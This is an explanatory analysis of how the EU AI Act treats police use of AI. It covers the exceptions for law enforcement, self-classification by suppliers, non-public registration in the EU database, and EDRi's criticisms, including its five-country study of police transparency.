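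In recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the lawmakers explain the exception by saying that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. But the same recital makes the check very light, since one of the two people can be the system's operator and it can be enough for the system to log their confirmations automatically. Having a second officer look at two photographs is a small burden compared with the harm of arresting the wrong person. A colleague may be unavailable in an emergency, but the exception is not limited to emergencies, and this is one of the coalition's strongest points.

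#### Urgent use before the paperwork is finished

A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, a national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems on the market, can allow earlier use on request. The permission is temporary and requires an exceptional reason, such as public security or protecting people's lives.

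In the version of the article published by the law firm activeMind.legal, the police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without that permission when there are urgent and exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They must then request permission without undue delay, during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

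Neither the September 2023 annex nor the April 2024 analysis objects to this provision. It is easier to justify than the exception to the two-person check, because it depends on an actual emergency and someone outside the police reviews it afterwards. Its weakness is the phrase "public security", which the coalition criticises elsewhere as an excuse authorities often misuse.

#### Suppliers that classify their own systems

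Under the Commission's original proposal, every system on the list of high-risk uses would have had to meet the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) now allows a provider to decide that its listed system is not high-risk if the system does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, the system might perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming reports by subject. Providers in every listed area can use this option, not only those in policing.

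The coalition had asked for the original classification in July 2023, and in April 2024 it blamed industry lobbying for the change. It warned of "free and deregulated procurement of surveillance systems" by the police. That goes too far, because the Act never lets a provider opt out if its system profiles individuals, as many of the systems the coalition fears most do. A provider that does opt out must document its reasoning before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it.

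The coalition was also wrong to say that providers supplying the police need not register these decisions. They must register them in the non-public part of the EU database. The omnibus has since removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration form for all such systems, which makes a doubtful classification harder to spot. An authority that becomes suspicious can still ask for the full assessment.

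#### The EU's large databases

The longest delay is for AI in the EU's shared migration and police databases, such as Eurodac and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people and stolen property. AI components that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The bans already apply to these systems.

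In 2023 the coalition opposed a proposal to exempt existing databases more or less permanently, so a deadline was a partial success. By April 2024 it objected that the delay gave authorities plenty of time to make the surveillance normal. Rebuilding systems that dozens of national authorities use every day takes years, but the people in these databases, including asylum seekers who are badly placed to discover or challenge an error, will be among the last to benefit from the Act.

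### A worked example: scoring the risk of reoffending

Suppose a police force buys software that scores every suspect's risk of reoffending. The AI Act has banned such software since February 2025 if the score comes only from profiling, for example from age, address and a personality questionnaire. Software that also uses facts about the person's conduct, such as documented violence in the present case, can fall outside the ban, and the Act lists it as high-risk.

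A supplier might therefore make a banned product legal by adding a few factual inputs. A court could decide that a product with only token additions is still banned, but someone would have to bring the case and find out how the score works. The coalition's complaint about loopholes in the bans is strongest here.

The supplier cannot use the opt-out in Article 6(3), because the software profiles people. The supplier has to manage the risks, test the software's accuracy, check the quality of the data and write technical documentation. It also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require an assessment by an outside body.

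The police must themselves follow the supplier's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and normally keep the software's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the software endangers people's rights, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority. Before first using it, they must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The omnibus lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment for this.

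The analysis published by Amnesty International finds that last duty weak. Deployers must list the risks and explain what they will do if harm occurs, but nothing expressly requires them to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. A police force could record that its software gives higher scores to people from poor districts, describe a complaints procedure and keep using the software. Negotiators also removed a duty to consult outsiders, including the people affected.

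Several rules are looser because the buyer is a police force. The force can leave sensitive operational data out of its reports on serious incidents, and its registration is not public. It could in theory start using the system before the conformity assessment is complete, though it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires a reoffending score. The two-person check does not apply because it covers only biometric identification.

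No judge has to approve the software or any individual score. The main supervisor is the national data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. An equality body that suspects discrimination can get the documents it needs through that supervisor, which must request them from the supplier or the police if necessary. All these high-risk duties start in December 2027 for new products and in August 2030 for older ones, so a police force that bought such software today could use it for more than three years before the duties applied.

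### The case for giving the police more room

Governments defend the exceptions mainly on the grounds that the crimes are serious and police have little time. A kidnapped child may be on a station platform for only a few minutes, and could die if officers have to wait for a judge. A tool that takes a year to approve is also not much use in an investigation that lasts three months. Europol adds that investigators now seize phones and servers holding far more messages and images than people can read, and that without AI they may miss evidence or victims.

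The coalition wants stricter rules for authorities that have power over people's liberty and asylum claims, because they have that power. It also believes that discrimination is so ingrained in police data that every system using the data will reproduce it. If that is right, better testing cannot solve the problem, which is why the coalition asked for bans where governments offered conditions.

The case for strict rules does not need a claim as strong as that last one. Software that matches a kidnapper's number plate does not raise the same problem as software that predicts who will offend, and a badly designed ban could stop both. But the governments' argument justifies fewer exemptions than they want. Urgency justifies starting a live search before a judge has ruled on it, and perhaps using a new tool before its assessment is complete. It does not justify letting the police use emotion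 recognition in an interview room, or letting a country drop the second check on a facial match when there is no hurry. The number of messages on a seized server does not justify scoring suspects by their personal characteristics either.

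## What can the public find out about AI used by the police?

The public will learn very little about police AI through the AI Act. The police must register their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public, and most of the Act's other transparency rules have exceptions for the police. People will learn more from national law, data protection authorities, journalists and campaigners.

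### Two systems in the EU database

The Commission has to set up the database. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, its contents must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable unless an exception applies. Suppliers must register their high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Private companies that use such systems don't have to register their use, which the coalition also criticised.

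Suppose a public employment office uses software that ranks applicants for jobs, and a police force uses software that scores suspects' risk of reoffending. Both systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 18 fields for the supplier's and the authority's entries together, and under the European Commission's *Article 49* the police version keeps only ten of them. The main fields compare as follows:

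| Information | Employment office | Police force |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and contact details | Public | Non-public |
| Product name and intended purpose | Public | Non-public |
| Data the system uses and how it works | Public | Left out |
| Whether it is still on the market, and in which countries | Public | Non-public |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | Public | Left out |
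| Supplier's declaration that it meets the Act's requirements | Public | Left out |
| Instructions for use | Public | Left out |
| Name and contact details of the authority using it | Public | Non-public |
| Link to the supplier's entry | Public | Non-public |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Public | Left out |
| Summary of the data protection impact assessment | Public | Left out |

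The information left out is also missing from the non-public part. A supervisor who opens the police entry will see who supplies the software and what it is for, but must ask separately how it works and what risks the police identified.

The entry contains even less information if the supplier has decided that its listed system is not high-risk. In other sectors, the supplier must state publicly which of the Act's conditions for opting out it relies on, but Article 49 omits that field for the police. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for all such systems. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry welcomed the plan and civil society heavily criticised it. The final amendments kept the duty to register but with fewer fields. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls this registration crucial for "public accountability", which is hard to reconcile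 with entries the public cannot read.

The non-public part covers only biometric, law enforcement, migration and border systems, so software that a police force uses to select recruits would go in the public part, as an employment system. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen, without assessing individuals, does not seem to be on the high-risk list, in which case the police would not have to register it anywhere.

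Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise police AI, usually the data protection authorities, may read the non-public part. Judges, defence lawyers, members of parliament and equality bodies have no access of their own. Read literally, Article 49 also excludes the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the use of AI by Europol and other EU bodies, though this looks like a drafting mistake.

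### A database that does not exist yet

The European Commission will not open its database of high-risk AI until the second half of 2027, according to *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026). The Commission has built a trial version, whose *Deployments* page lists 22 uses of AI. These entries appear to be test data, since the organisations have names such as "HRAIS DEPLOYER1".

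The 2026 amendments left it unclear whether high-risk systems must be registered yet. They postponed the main high-risk duties but not the article on registration, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats the registration duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so until then there is arguably nothing to register.

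### Impact assessments, notices and trials

No authority has to publish its full fundamental rights impact assessment. Unlike the employment office, the police do not have to publish a summary through the database. They must still send the results to their supervisor, unless the supervisor has let them use the system early for exceptional reasons such as public security.

Under Article 26(11), anyone who uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must also tell those people that the system is being used. The employment office would have to tell applicants that software had helped rank them. For the police, the same paragraph refers instead to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law that applies to them.

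Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires the police to make general information available, such as why they process personal data and how to complain, and to give individuals more detail "in specific cases". National law can let the police delay or withhold that detail to protect an investigation, public or national security, or other people's rights. The article does not mention AI, and a suspect could therefore read everything on a police website without learning that software had scored them.

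The suspect may also have a right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It does not exclude the police, though other EU or national laws can restrict this right, and few people will use it if they don't know the software exists.

For trials of unfinished systems in real conditions, public access to information differs less between the police and other sectors than the coalition's criticism suggests. Companies must register these trials, but outside policing, only the supervisors and the Commission can read the entries unless the company agrees to publication. Trials for the police go in the non-public part of the register, without a summary of the test plan.

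The AI Act normally requires a company to get people's consent before it tests a high-risk system on them. A trial for law enforcement can go ahead without consent, so people might never know that they took part. This is allowed only if asking for consent would make the test impossible, the test does them no harm, and the tester deletes their data afterwards.

The Act requires some public reporting on live facial recognition. The police must notify supervisory authorities each time they use it in a public space, and the Commission must publish yearly figures, without sensitive operational details. The police must also report each year on searches of recorded footage, but only to the supervisory authorities.

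### Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties, which apply to many systems that are not high-risk. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a machine. Companies must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. The omnibus kept the starting date of 2 August 2026 but gave older content generators until 2 December to add the marking.

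Each duty has an exception for systems that the law allows for fighting crime. Some of these exceptions are easy to defend. A chatbot that poses as a child to catch an abuser would be useless if it had to disclose that it was a machine. The chatbot exception sensibly excludes systems that the public use to report crimes, so someone reporting a stolen bicycle must still be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine.

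The exception for emotion recognition is much harder to justify. It can cover a suspect in an interview room, who already knows about the investigation, so telling them that software is analysing their face would rarely compromise it. The police need a legal basis and appropriate safeguards, but the Act does not specify the safeguards. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, which it drafted in 2026, can help interpret the exceptions, but they do not bind the courts.

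### EDRi's demand for an equal duty to register

In the September 2023 statement on Amnesty International's website, EDRi and its partners demanded that police, migration and security agencies have the same duty as other public authorities to register high-risk uses of AI. The duty would also have covered their suppliers, and the entries would have been public. The signatories also wanted authorities to register real-world trials and report openly on tests in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision. They opposed a general sandbox exemption for "sensitive operational data", which they called vague and broad.

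The negotiators required police to register their high-risk AI systems, but not publicly. In its April 2024 analysis, published by Amnesty International, the coalition objected that the public would not even learn that an authority uses a high-risk system, so affected people, journalists, researchers and campaigners could not hold the authority to account.

This is the coalition's most practical objection, because most of the Act's remedies depend on someone making a complaint or request. People who do not know about a system cannot complain about it or ask for an explanation, and campaign groups cannot compare how it treats different ethnic groups. An equality body can request documents through the police's supervisor, but only if it knows they exist.

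### What EDRi found in five countries

EDRi returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, a study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues. It covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia, and Berthélémy managed the project. The researchers give their views in separate country reports, and EDRi gives its views in the concluding report.

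According to EDRi, all five countries lack a sufficiently detailed legal basis for police analysis of large datasets and are not open about what they do. This secrecy also hampered the study. Some researchers sent freedom of information requests to ministries, with limited success. In Bulgaria, the researchers found only one public document that explicitly discusses new police technologies, a 2020 government paper on AI. Bulgarian law lists several automated systems, including biometric ones, but the only technical detail available is that the interior ministry uses "specialised software".

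Publication rules did not always keep the public informed. A Greek decree requires the police to post on their website any decision to install a public surveillance system, but they had not done so. The German state of Hesse has a law on its police data platform, which uses software from the American company Palantir, but little information about how the platform works is public.

People also struggle to find out what information the police hold on them. All five countries let the police refuse requests for this information on grounds that are too broad or that the directive does not contain. In October 2024 the French data protection authority found that many people did not know they were in the national criminal records database, where the police may use facial recognition on millions of images. It also found a large backlog of requests and gave the authorities two years to comply.

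Berthélémy gave one example in a 2022 article. Dutch police had labelled a political activist a potential terrorist and sent his data to Europol. When he asked to see it, the police suggested that Europol delete the data, which would have avoided the need to disclose it. Europol deleted it, though not permanently, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that permanent deletion would have been a serious breach of Europol's rules.

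The study says little about the AI Act directly, but argues that the Act's weak transparency rules undermine people's access to effective remedies, and refers to the coalition's 2024 analysis for details. It therefore calls on governments to publish a database, which the Act does not require, of the technologies their police use, with technical details, purposes, data sources and the results of impact assessments. This would require more of the police than of the employment office, which only has to publish summaries of its assessments.

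Most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024, before any of the Act's rules on police AI applied, so it cannot show how well those rules work. The German part concentrates on Hamburg, and the study includes no Nordic or Baltic country. The study does show how little some police forces publish when nobody requires them to, and the non-public database will not change that.

### Does the existence of a tool have to be secret?

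The argument for keeping part of the register non-public is that a fully public one would show criminals what the police can do and where the gaps are. A gang that knew which messaging services the police could monitor would switch to another. Supervisors can still check the systems on the public's behalf. If a police force has developed its own high-risk system, supervisory staff with security clearance can inspect the technical documents immediately.

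This argument justifies secrecy about operations, and sometimes about a tool's exact capabilities, but it is a much less convincing reason to hide that a police force has the tool. None of the ten fields in a police entry names a suspect, a place under surveillance or the date of a search. The existence of such tools is not generally a secret either. French law openly allows the police to search criminal records by face, and AlgorithmWatch has reported on the facial recognition system that the Slovenian police have used since 2014. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the law behind police data processing should be clear and its effects foreseeable, which is difficult if the public may not know what kind of technology the police are using.

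Supervisors sometimes stop unlawful systems by themselves, but it can take years. Czech police ran live facial recognition at Prague airport for seven years, from 2018 until August 2025, when they switched it off after an inspection by the data protection authority. An EDRi member credits the AI Act in the title of its article on the case.

In other cases that EDRi cites, outside groups raised concerns. Homo Digitalis in Greece successfully challenged handheld facial recognition devices, and La Quadrature du Net stopped the police from filming protests in Paris with drones. A Belgian group warned about police drones in Brussels months before the supervisor found the flights illegal. EDRi chose examples that favour its argument, but these groups could act only because they knew about the equipment.

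A better rule would make the ten fields public by default and let a police force withhold one if it convinces its supervisor that publication would endanger its work. The police have to fill in those fields anyway, so this would add little work. It would give a defendant's lawyer a reason to ask how the software reached a particular score, though the fields themselves would not explain that.
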